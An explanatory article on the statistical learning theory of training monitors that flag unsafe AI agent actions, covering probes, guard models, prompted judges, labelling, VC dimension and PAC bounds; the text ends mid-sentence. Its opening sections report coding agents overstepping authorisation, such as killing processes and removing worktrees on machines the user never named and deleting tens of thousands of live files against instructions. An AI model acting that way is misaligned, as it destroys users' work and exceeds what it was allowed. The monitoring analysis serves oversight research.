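# How many labelled episodes it takes to train a classifier that flags unsafe AI agent behaviour

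## Episodes, steps and labels

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages, and that reads each result before choosing its next action. Agents sometimes do things their users never authorised, so developers run a second program alongside the agent, called a monitor, which reads the agent's behaviour and classifies it as safe or unsafe. One way to build a monitor is to train it on past runs that people or other models have labelled. How many labelled runs this takes is a question for statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates the amount of data to the reliability of what a program learns from it. The theory usually counts independent examples, but each decision in an agent's run depends on the earlier ones.

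### One episode of a coding agent

An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task. It consists of steps, each of which is one action by the agent and the observation that follows, such as a command and its output. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a family of safety classifiers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also represents an episode as a sequence of action and observation pairs. Much of the literature calls an episode a "trajectory".

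OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, describes a typical unsafe episode. A user inside OpenAI had authorised the model, working as a coding agent, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find the three names where it looked. Without asking, it picked three other machines, killed the processes running on them and force-removed their worktrees (folders holding working copies of code). It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost, and stopped after the user objected.

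An agent can behave unsafely in this sense without malice. OpenAI attributes most such cases to overeagerness and to treating any action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 wiped some users' home directories, which OpenAI said happened in a handful of cases and called an honest mistake.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case that illustrates why a step should include the observation as well as the action, though the account rests on a since-deleted Reddit post. A developer had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent cleared out 614 folders that were pointers to the live files, and 48,218 live files disappeared. Only what the folders pointed to and what disappeared afterwards distinguished this action from the harmless clearing of a test folder.

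### Three kinds of monitor

Some monitors read an episode after it has ended. Others check each action before it runs, so they must decide without the observation that the action will produce. In *DreamGuard*'s formulation of the second setting (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor receives the task instruction, the history so far and the proposed action.

A probe is a small classifier on the agent's activations, the numbers that the agent's neural network computes while it processes text. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) use a linear probe in *The Agent Knew*. They average the activations over a chosen stretch of text into a vector φ and compute the score w·φ + b, where the weights w and the constant b are set by training. The monitor raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. They put the computation needed to run the probe at about a hundred-millionth of the agent's own. A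 probe needs access to the agent's internals, which outsiders have only for models with open weights.

A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned, which means training it further on labelled episodes to adjust its weights until it tends to output the right verdict. The *AgentDoG* guard models have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct verdict.

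A prompted judge is a language model that works from written instructions, with no training on labelled episodes. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge is Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about the actions that the quick pass flagged. Anthropic later made auto mode the default on several plans of its coding agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

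The number of labelled episodes matters most for probes and guard models, because their weights are trained on the labels. Builders of prompted judges use labels only to measure how often the judge errs and to tune its instructions. Comparing a probe with a judge can therefore mislead, since the probe may do better because it was trained on labels and not because it uses activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) separates the two effects by training a simple word-count classifier on the same labelled calls as the probe.

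### Three kinds of label

Labels differ in how much they tell the learner. The virtual-machine episode could carry any of these:

| Kind of label | In the virtual-machine episode | Labels per episode of T steps |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for the episode | Unsafe | 1 |
| Position of the first unsafe step | The step that killed processes on a machine the user had not named | 1 |
| A verdict on every step | Search: safe; killing processes: unsafe; removing folders: unsafe; acknowledging the loss: safe | T |

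*AgentDoG* counts an episode as unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe. Labels on every step therefore determine where the first unsafe step is, if there is one, and that is enough to label the episode. But an "unsafe" label on a 50-step episode doesn't identify which steps were unsafe, and the position of the first unsafe step doesn't determine the labels of the steps after it.

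One label per episode is the least informative kind of labelling and also the most common. *StepSafe* (2026) says that public benchmarks release their labels in this form, and Lin and colleagues say the same of most existing benchmarks. *DriftNet* (2026) notes that ATBench, the 500-episode test set used to score the *AgentDoG* models, has no step labels.

Researchers who want step-level labels either add them to finished episodes or plan them before the episode runs. For *StepSafe*, a language model read each finished unsafe episode and located the first observable warning sign, the point at which the agent's behaviour became unsafe, and the last action that someone could still have prevented. Lin and colleagues applied rules specific to each benchmark, had a language model propose labels, and had two people review them. *StepGuard* (2026) plans each unsafe episode around one chosen action,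 so the position of the first unsafe step is set before the episode runs. Every executed action is then labelled separately.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) combined generation with human review. Its 9,429 episodes of coding agents average 12.7 steps, and each unsafe episode has its first unsafe step marked. Annotators with a background in security engineering agreed on the position of that step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for this kind of judgement, but the annotators still chose different steps in some episodes.

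Part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data. If a labeller marks all three steps as unsafe, the monitor learns to stop agents from moving files, whereas if only the link is marked, it learns to wait until the data is about to be exposed. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) labels a step unsafe only if it directly carries out an attack or is harmful in itself, and warns that the other steps of a malicious episode are not necessarily free of risk. The virtual-machine episode is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent chose three substitute machines before any damage occurred.

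### Errors and sample complexity

A monitor makes a false positive when it flags safe behaviour and a false negative when it misses unsafe behaviour. Anthropic reports that its judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, which Anthropic treats as benign traffic, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its authorisation. The 17% is about nine actions, so it is far less certain than the 0.4%.

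Learning theory often combines the false-negative and false-positive rates into one number, the error, which is the probability of a wrong verdict. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, the error equals p times the false-negative rate plus (1 − p) times the false-positive rate. The training error is the share of wrong verdicts on the examples the monitor learned from. The test error is the probability of a wrong verdict on a new case from the same source, and developers estimate it on labelled cases kept out of training. A monitor that has only memorised its examples has a training error of zero but may do no better than guessing on new cases.

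How far the training error can be trusted depends on the number of examples and on how they arose. The standard theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: each comes from the same probability distribution, and knowing one gives no information about another beyond what the distribution already gives. It also fixes a hypothesis class, the set of monitors among which training can choose. Sample complexity is then the smallest number n of labelled examples that guarantees a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Two small numbers express the statement:

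- ε (epsilon) is the test error that the developer is willing to tolerate. Where no monitor in the class is perfect, ε is instead the tolerated excess over the best monitor in the class.
- δ (delta) is the probability that the guarantee fails, because chance has delivered an unrepresentative set of training examples.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the guarantee is that for at least 95% of possible training sets of size n, the trained monitor errs on at most 5% of new cases.

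Suppose a monitor, fixed before anyone looks at the data, has an error rate above 5%. The chance that it judges one random example correctly is below 0.95, and the chance that it judges n independent examples all correctly is below 0.95^n, which is 0.0485 at n = 59. If a developer accepts a monitor only when it judges all 59 examples correctly, a monitor with an error rate above 5% will therefore pass less than one time in twenty. Training needs more examples than this because it searches through many monitors, and one of them may fit the data by luck. Theorists measure the richness of this class of monitors by its VC dimension.

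The multiplication in that calculation is valid only for independent examples, and the steps of one episode are neither independent nor identically distributed. They share a task, a user and a set of files, and each action depends on everything that came before it. Once the agent had settled on the wrong three machines, that mistake led it both to kill the processes and to remove the folders, so the label on one action helps predict the label on the other. Fayyazi and colleagues found a similar dependence when they tried to steer agents away from unauthorised actions. Correcting a single turn often only delayed the violation, because the next turn began from a context that still favoured it. The distribution also shifts during an episode, because a coding agent tends to read and search early and to edit, delete and report later. Separate episodes are i.i.d., even though their steps are not,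 if a developer draws tasks at random from one pool, runs the same agent on each and resets the environment in between.

Actual collections of episodes often don't follow that recipe. Felicia and colleagues generated theirs from 127 incident patterns, and paired many unsafe episodes with a matching safe episode on the same task. Fayyazi and colleagues ran more than 200,000 episodes from 24 task templates. They found that failures cluster by template, so they compared episodes only within a template to prevent a monitor from scoring well just by recognising the task. In such data, even the number of episodes is higher than the number of independent examples.

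### The example used throughout

The remaining calculations use one invented case. A developer has m = 1,000 labelled episodes of a coding agent, drawn independently, each T = 50 steps long. That is longer than the test episodes in the literature, which average about 9 turns in ATBench and 12.7 steps in *StepShield*, but short for an agent that works through a large code base. The monitor is a linear classifier that uses 100 features, the numbers x₁, …, x₁₀₀, to summarise each step or, if it classifies whole episodes, each episode. It outputs "unsafe" when w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b is greater than zero, so training sets 101 numbers. The developer wants ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

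With one verdict per episode, the developer has 1,000 labels. With a verdict on every step, there are 50,000. If each step counted as an example, two episodes would supply 100 examples, more than the 59 in the calculation above, but few developers would accept a monitor based on two runs. Treating each episode as a single example is safe but may waste most of the labelling. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) explains that this gives an effective sample size of only m, the number of episodes, while other bounds divide the total number of steps by the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for a process's earlier state to stop affecting its current one. *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) gives a more favourable result under its own assumptions. Once there are enough independent chains relative to the number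 of features, the error falls as fast as it would with mT independent examples, where T is the number of steps per episode. The developer's 1,000 labelled episodes could therefore count as 1,000 examples, 50,000, or something in between.

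## The capacity of a class of monitors

The 59 examples calculated earlier are enough for one monitor fixed in advance, but training chooses from a whole class of monitors. The linear monitor in the running example has 101 adjustable numbers and so infinitely many settings, so simply counting the monitors in the class won't work. But many settings give identical verdicts on any particular set of episodes, so the theory instead counts patterns of verdicts on finitely many inputs. An input is whatever the monitor reads, either one step or one episode. *Week 2* (2026), from the Topics in Learning Theory course notes, explains this approach.

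### Shattering and the VC dimension

A hypothesis class shatters a set of n inputs if, for each of the 2^n ways of labelling them "safe" or "unsafe", some monitor in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began developing the theory in the 1960s. On a shattered set, training can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the monitor will do well on new cases.

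To prove that a class has dimension d, one must find a set of d inputs that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1. Suppose a monitor reduces each episode to one risk score and flags the episode when the score is at least a. The monitor can flag or pass any single episode, depending on a. But if two episodes have scores of 0.3 and 0.7, no value of a flags the first and passes the second. No other pair of episodes can be shattered either, so the class has dimension 1.

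Monitors that flag scores between two values a and b can label two episodes with different scores in all four possible ways. With three episodes, no such monitor can flag the lowest and highest scores while passing the one in between, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

If the monitor uses two scores, each episode is a point in the plane, and a linear rule flags everything on one side of a straight line. When three episodes form a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side. Since the rule can flag either side, this gives all eight labellings. (Three points in a row can't be shattered, because no line separates the middle one from both ends, but a dimension of at least 3 requires only one shattered set of three.) No set of four points can be shattered. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can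 separate it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross. Linear rules in the plane therefore have dimension 3.

By the same reasoning, a linear rule on k features has dimension k + 1, as *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) proves. The rule can fit every labelling of these k + 1 inputs: one whose features are all zero, and k that each have a different feature equal to 1 and the rest zero. With labels written as +1 or −1, it does so when each weight equals the label of the input that has that feature, and the constant b equals half the label of the all-zero input. Then b alone decides the verdict on the all-zero input and is too small to change the verdict on any other.

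For any k + 2 inputs with k features, there is some labelling that no linear rule can produce. By Radon's theorem, any k + 2 points in k dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, where a group's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove the theorem by attaching an extra coordinate equal to 1 to every point. This gives k + 2 vectors in k + 1 dimensions, so some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero, and the signs of the weights determine the two groups. A linear rule that flagged one group and passed the other would have to both flag and pass any point the hulls share.

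In the running example k = 100, so d = 101 if the features can vary independently. If 70 of the 100 features were linear combinations of the other 30, the inputs would span only 30 dimensions and d would be 31.

### The growth function and Sauer's lemma

The growth function Γ(n) is the largest number of different labellings that a class produces on any n inputs. Up to n = d it equals 2^n, by the definition of d. Beyond d it falls behind very quickly, as the small cases show:

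| Inputs (n) | Threshold on one score (d = 1) | Interval on one score (d = 2) | Line in the plane (d = 3) | All labellings (2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 382 | 1,048,576 |

Sauer's lemma states that every class of finite dimension behaves this way. If C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i inputs out of n, then

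Γ(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

and for n ≥ d the right-hand side is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. With d fixed, this is a polynomial in n. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the result first, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, and Sauer and Shelah rediscovered it.

Sutherland's proof first shows that, on any finite set of inputs, the number of labellings a class produces is at most the number of subsets it shatters. It picks an input on which two monitors disagree and splits the class into the monitors that flag it and those that pass it. The two halves have no labellings in common, so the number of labellings for the full class is the sum of the numbers for the halves. If both halves shatter the same subset, the full class shatters that subset both with and without the chosen input, so counting it once for each half does not overstate the total. Repeating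 the split reduces the claim to classes that produce only one labelling, for which it is obvious. Since the class shatters no subset larger than d, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets of size d or less, which is the sum in the lemma.

For the running example, the lemma limits the linear monitor to about 10^144 labellings of 1,000 episodes. There are about 10^301 possible labellings, so the monitor can produce fewer than one in 10^156 of them.

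By the earlier calculation, the chance that a bad monitor (one with an error rate above 5%) fits n independent examples is below 0.95^n. If the class contained only Γ(n) different monitors, the probability that at least one bad monitor fits all n examples would be below Γ(n) × 0.95^n. If Γ(n) = 2^n, this product is 1.9^n, which grows with n, so the bound gives no guarantee. If Γ(n) grows only as a polynomial, the product eventually falls towards zero. This argument is rough because which monitors count as different depends on the examples drawn. The full proof handles this by comparing the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, which changes the constants but not the conclusion.

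Sutherland derives a version that holds even when no monitor in the class is perfect. A monitor's test error may exceed its training error, and the largest such gap in the class has an expected value of at most √(2 ln Γ(n) / n). With Γ(n) = 2^n the bound is about 1.2 for every n, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. With d = 101 and n = 1,000 the bound is about 0.82, which is still very weak, but it shrinks as n grows.

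A class with infinite VC dimension has no such guarantee. Sutherland's *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (2025) considers n training examples and a class that shatters some set of 2n inputs. If cases are drawn uniformly from that set and coin flips decide their labels, the training examples cover at most half of the set, and the learner can only guess on the rest. So for every training method there is a distribution that some monitor in the class labels perfectly, but on which the trained monitor has at least a one-in-seven chance of mislabelling more than an eighth of new cases. This applies to any developer with 50 or fewer labelled episodes when d = 101, and to every developer when d is infinite, however many episodes they collect. A class is therefore learnable for every distribution, at a rate fixed in advance, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

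The word "every" makes this a worst-case statement. The hard distribution depends on the training method and on n, and nothing implies that real coding agents produce a similar one.

### Judges chosen among prompts

A developer who tunes a prompted judge also searches a class of monitors, because each wording of the instructions gives a different judge. If the underlying model always gives the same verdict for the same prompt and input, each prompt defines one monitor. If the instructions are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^200 = 10^1,000 possible prompts.

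The class is enormous but finite, so its capacity is modest. Lecture notes from Princeton University show that shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d different monitors, so d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of monitors. Here that is about 3,300. Bounds for finite classes usually contain the natural logarithm of the size instead, which is about 2,300. Each extra token in the prompt adds about 11.5 to the natural logarithm, so capacity grows in proportion to the length of the instructions.

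Both numbers overstate what tuning can do, since most sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish and many sensible prompts produce the same verdicts. The class can also be much smaller. If a developer writes 20 prompts before looking at any labels and keeps the one that does best, the class has 20 members, the natural logarithm of its size is about 3, and its dimension is at most 4. But if the developer rewrites the prompt after studying the judge's mistakes, the class is larger than the 20 versions tried, because other labels would have led to other prompts. A safe count includes every prompt that could have resulted.

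### Neural networks

For guard models, which are neural networks, the standard result comes from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. They consider networks in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a piecewise linear function to it. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Let W be the number of weights, L the number of layers, and d(W, L) the largest VC dimension that any such network can have. Then for some constants c and C,

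c · W L log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W L log W.

The upper and lower bounds on capacity agree up to a constant factor unless the network has almost as many layers as weights. Capacity therefore grows slightly faster than the number of weights times the number of layers.

The upper bound comes from counting labellings layer by layer. Bartlett and colleagues fix the inputs and divide the space of possible weights into regions where, for each input, every unit stays on the same linear piece. Within a region, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights, and a classical theorem limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can take. Multiplying that limit by the number of regions bounds the growth function. Weights near the input add more capacity than weights near the output because they affect every layer above them.

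The lower bound is proved by constructing a network that stores the labels in its weights. The binary digits of certain weights encode the desired labels, the first layer selects one of these weights, and the later layers extract the right digit. A deeper network can extract more digits from each weight, which is why depth appears in the formula.

The *AgentDoG* guard models have at least 4 billion weights. With 4 billion weights and, say, 30 layers, W L log W is a few trillion. This is only a rough indication of scale, because Bartlett and colleagues leave the constants unspecified and guard models are not piecewise linear. They are transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations together and apply exponentials. A cruder count avoids both problems. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, 4 billion weights have 2^(64 billion) possible settings, and the argument for finite classes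 gives d ≤ 64 billion for any architecture. The construction with stored labels can exceed this bound only because it stores more than 16 bits in a weight.

Even the smaller figure, 64 billion, is 64,000 times the size of a collection of a million labelled episodes. The bound therefore offers no assurance about a guard model fine-tuned on a few thousand episodes, though such a model may still work. The VC dimension covers every possible setting of the weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that already handles language and code, and usually changes the weights only slightly. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) note the same gap between theory and practice in machine learning generally. Practitioners often get excellent results by training very rich models until they fit the training set perfectly, which classical theory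 would treat as overfitting.

A developer can also shrink the class by freezing weights during fine-tuning. The upper bound comes from counting sign patterns as the weights vary, so frozen weights add no variables to the polynomials. If the developer freezes everything except the final layer, the guard model becomes a linear rule on the activations entering that layer, and the dimension of the class is the number of those activations plus one.

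### One parameter and infinite capacity

Capacity does not always follow the number of adjustable parameters, though it roughly has so far. A standard counterexample is the rule that flags a number x when sin(ax) is positive, which has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, as both the Princeton notes and Boyd-Graber's *Introduction to Machine Learning* point out.

A short construction shows how. Place the inputs at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To obtain the labels safe, unsafe, safe on the first three, write a 1 for each "safe" and a 0 for each "unsafe", and set a = π × (1 + 1×10 + 0×100 + 1×1,000) = 1,011π. Then:

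- At x = 0.1 the angle is 101.1π, which is equivalent to 1.1π, and the sine is negative: safe.
- At x = 0.01 the angle is 10.11π, equivalent to 0.11π, and the sine is positive: unsafe.
- At x = 0.001 the angle is 1.011π, and the sine is negative: safe.

Each input shifts the decimal point so that the digit for that input determines the sign. The method works for any number of inputs with any labels, because a longer list of labels only needs a longer number. As in the network that stores its labels, the capacity comes from the digits of the parameter a. If a were limited to 64 bits, the class would have at most 2^64 members and so a dimension of at most 64.

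Nobody would build a monitor this way, but the example shows that a small number of parameters does not by itself guarantee low capacity, and that the 101 in the running example comes from the geometry of linear rules.

### Linear rules with a wide margin

A linear probe that reads a vector of 4,096 activations for each episode has a VC dimension of 4,097. With only 1,000 episodes, there will usually be a linear rule that fits any given labelling, even a random one. Going by VC dimension alone, a developer with 1,000 labelled episodes has little reason to trust such a probe.

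A linear monitor can need fewer labelled episodes if the safe and unsafe episodes lie far apart. The margin γ of a linear rule separating them is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Let R be the largest norm (length) of any input vector. Only the ratio R/γ matters, because multiplying all activations by ten multiplies both R and γ by ten. Alon and colleagues show that if there are at least (R/γ)² activations, the capacity of linear rules with margin γ is of order (R/γ)² and does not grow with the number of activations.

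The upper bound in this result goes back to the Perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. For simplicity, we assume the boundary passes through the origin; allowing a constant b changes only the constant factor. The algorithm starts with the weight vector w = 0 and reads the examples one at a time. Whenever it gets one wrong, it adds the input to w if the label is "unsafe" and subtracts it if the label is "safe". Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to a boundary that separates the data with margin γ.

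- Each correction raises w·u by at least γ, so after M corrections w·u ≥ Mγ.
- Each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the algorithm makes one only when w points the wrong way for that input. After M corrections the length of w is at most R√M.
- Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

The Perceptron thus makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many activations there are. Linear rules that keep every input at least γ from the boundary therefore cannot produce every labelling of more than (R/γ)² inputs. If they could, an opponent could present the inputs one by one and label each the opposite of what the Perceptron predicts. One of these rules would fit the labels, yet the Perceptron would have made more than (R/γ)² mistakes.

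The lower bound uses (R/γ)² inputs, each with a different activation equal to R and zeros elsewhere. For any labelling, each of these activations gets a weight of +γ/R or −γ/R to match its input's label. The resulting weight vector has length 1, and every input lies exactly γ from the boundary, on the correct side.

If R/γ = 10, the probe's capacity is of order 100, about the same as that of the linear monitor with 100 features in the running example. If R/γ = 100, the formula gives 10,000, which is more than the ordinary dimension of 4,097, so the margin no longer improves the bound.

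The margin helps this much only because the rule is linear. Alon and colleagues also consider monitors whose boundary can have any shape, as long as safe and unsafe inputs are at least γ apart. For inputs with k features and norm at most 1, the capacity of this class is between (c/γ)^k and (C/γ)^k for some constants c and C, so it grows exponentially with k.

### Partial concept classes

The margin argument doesn't fit the definition of VC dimension given earlier, because the margin depends on the data as well as the rule. The same rule may have a wide margin on one set of episodes and a narrow one on another, so a developer can't get a smaller class just by deleting the linear rules with narrow margins. The Perceptron can output any linear rule, and the class of all linear rules on 4,096 activations still has dimension 4,097.

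Partial concept classes resolve this by letting each concept label an input safe, unsafe or undefined. For the margin problem, a concept is undefined on every input closer than γ to its boundary. A set of n inputs is shattered if the concepts in the class produce all 2^n labellings of it that use only safe and unsafe. Under this definition, the VC dimension of the class is of order (R/γ)². Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, just as for ordinary classes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) shows that the number of examples needed also depends on the dimension as it does for ordinary classes, up to a constant factor, even when no concept in the class labels every example correctly. (R/γ)² can therefore replace d in such bounds.

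The training method matters more for partial classes than in the classical theory. For an ordinary class of finite dimension, any method that picks the monitor with the fewest training errors will learn, but with partial classes this can fail even in trivial cases. Suppose each concept in a class labels one half of the possible inputs "safe" and leaves the other half undefined, with one concept for every way of choosing the half. The rule "always safe" is then correct on every input that can occur, but it isn't in the class. A learner that has to choose from the class must guess which half is in use, and each undefined verdict counts as an error.

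The probe carries a similar danger. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 episodes, infinitely many linear rules may fit the training labels perfectly, and some will have boundaries very close to the examples. The margin bound supports methods that seek a large margin, such as the support vector machine, which selects the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples, but it doesn't support every rule that fits the labels.

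The developer also doesn't need to know the margin in advance. Alon and colleagues recover an older bound that uses the R and γ measured on the training set. They list partial classes with different values of R/γ, divide the permitted failure probability δ among them, and use the class that the data fit. This adds a few logarithmic factors to the bound.

The guarantee does not cover inputs where the concepts are undefined. *From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin* (Tubul, Tamar and colleagues, 2025) applies margin bounds to classifiers that predict whether a robot arm will hit an obstacle, and its first bound does not cover positions close to an obstacle. Narrowing this excluded zone covers more positions but makes the required number of examples grow without limit. The guaranteed margin also shrinks rapidly as the robot gains joints. With six joints and an excluded zone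 of 0.1 (in a space whose sides have length 1), the formula requires more than 10^20 examples. A bound that does not depend on dimension is therefore useful only where the margin stays wide as dimensions are added.

The same trade-off applies to monitors. In the agnostic case, every episode inside the margin counts as an error for the best concept in the class, so a wider margin lowers the capacity but raises the error against which the learner is measured. The episodes near the boundary may well matter most. When an agent has moved a confidential file to a shared workspace but has not yet published a link, its activations may lie between those of routine file handling and those of a leak. A probe can have a wide margin on a benchmark simply because the benchmark contains few episodes of this kind.

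## Accuracy, confidence and noisy labels

A finite VC dimension means that some finite number of labelled episodes is enough. How many depends on the accuracy and confidence the developer wants, and on whether any monitor in the class could be perfect. The figures below assume that the examples are independent and that each episode has one verdict.

The standard promise goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. Write L(h) for the test error of a monitor h, and L* for the lowest test error in the class. A training method learns the class if, for every ε and δ, there is a number n(ε, δ) such that any training set of at least that size yields a monitor ĥ with

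L(ĥ) ≤ L* + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. In the realizable case, the guarantee has to hold only for distributions that some monitor in the class labels perfectly, so L* = 0. In the agnostic case, it has to hold for every distribution. Because n(ε, δ) cannot depend on the distribution, a developer can compute it without knowing anything about the agent, but it must be large enough for the worst possible distribution.

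### A finite class of monitors

Suppose the class has N members, such as the 20 prompts that a developer wrote before looking at any labels, and suppose one of them is perfect. Training keeps a monitor that makes no mistakes on the n examples. A bad monitor, with an error above ε, passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so some bad monitor passes with probability at most N e^(−εn). This is at most δ when

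n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 20 prompts and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 120 episodes, about twice what a single fixed monitor needs.

If no monitor is perfect, one mistake no longer rules a monitor out, and training has to compare error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such a rate can be. For one fixed monitor and n independent examples, the training error falls short of the test error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for overshooting. Set t = ε/2 and suppose that no monitor's training error is too low by that much, and that the best monitor's training error is not too high by that much. Training picks the monitor ĥ with the lowest training error, so

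L(ĥ) ≤ training error of ĥ + ε/2 ≤ training error of the best monitor + ε/2 ≤ L* + ε.

There are N + 1 ways for this to go wrong, each with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). The union bound then gives the condition that Sutherland states for finite classes:

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln((N + 1)/δ).

For the 20 prompts this comes to about 4,800 episodes, 40 times the earlier figure of 120. Halving ε doubles the earlier figure to 240 but roughly quadruples this one, to 19,300.

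A gap of 5 percentage points between two monitors' error rates is easier to detect when the rates are near zero. If the rates are 0% and 5%, then on 100 episodes the worse monitor makes about five mistakes and the other makes none, so a single mistake identifies the worse one. If the rates are 20% and 25%, the monitors make 20 and 25 mistakes on average, but each count has a standard deviation of about 4, so the worse monitor will quite often look better. Random variation in a measured error rate shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many episodes.

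Raising confidence takes far fewer extra episodes than raising accuracy, because the number of episodes depends on δ only through its logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds 46 episodes to the 120.

### Replacing the size of the class by its dimension

For the linear monitor in the running example, ln N is infinite. The comparison with a second, imaginary sample leaves at most Γ(2n) distinguishable monitors, and by Sauer's lemma ln Γ(2n) is at most d ln(2en/d). This expression takes over the role of ln N. The resulting classical bound, which Høgsgaard (2025) states in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, says that with probability at least 1 − δ every monitor in the class that makes no mistakes on n training examples has a test error of at most

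(2/n) · (d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

This bound replaces the logarithm of the class size, used for a finite class, with d times an extra logarithmic factor, which is about 11 in the running example.

Whether that factor is necessary depends on what training may return. A proper learner must return a monitor from the class, and Høgsgaard cites classes of every dimension d for which proper learners need on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε examples. An improper learner may return a monitor outside the class, such as a majority vote of several linear monitors, which is usually not linear. Steve Hanneke proved in 2016 that a suitable majority vote needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

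His vote used a large number of monitors, each trained on a carefully chosen part of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that three monitors are enough. The developer splits the labelled episodes into three equal blocks, fits one monitor to each block with no training errors, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the monitors are wrong. Because the blocks are independent, the monitors' errors overlap so little that the extra logarithm disappears.

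In the agnostic case, a single monitor with the fewest training errors does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Its excess error is on the order of √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) recall in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, so keeping the excess to ε takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. The proof of this bound groups monitors with nearly identical verdicts at finer and finer scales, so that the union bound does not count near-duplicates in full.

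### Why both rates are necessary

No training method can improve on 1/ε or 1/ε² for every distribution. For the realizable case, Sutherland takes d inputs that the class shatters, makes one of them very common, and lets the other d − 1 share a total probability of (d − 1)/(4n). There is a reasonable chance that the n examples include fewer than half of the rare inputs, and the learner can then only guess the labels of the rest, because the set is shattered. For every training method, some distribution of this form makes the error exceed (d − 1)/(32n) with probability greater than 1/100.

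With 1,000 episodes and d = 101, this means a hundred rare kinds of episode that together make up 2.5% of the agent's runs, and an error above 0.3%. The error falls only in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many episodes. The ln(1/δ)/ε part of the requirement arises because a kind of episode that makes up a share ε of all runs is missing from the training set with probability (1 − ε)^n.

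For the agnostic case, the hard distribution has d kinds of episode, each with a probability of being labelled "unsafe" that is slightly above or below one half. If that probability differs from one half by β, finding out which side it falls on takes on the order of 1/β² labels of that kind, which is where the square comes from. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, worked out the worst case exactly. The best possible method takes a majority vote among the labels seen for each kind, and its expected excess error approaches 0.17 √(d/n) as n/d grows. With fewer than about 1,170 episodes in the running example, no training method can keep the expected excess error below 0.05 for every distribution.

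### When the best monitor is nearly perfect

Many classes of monitors fall between these cases, with a best member that errs on perhaps 2% of episodes. The number of mistakes such a monitor makes on n examples has a standard deviation of roughly √(L*n), so comparisons should become easier as L* falls. A bound that reflects this has the form

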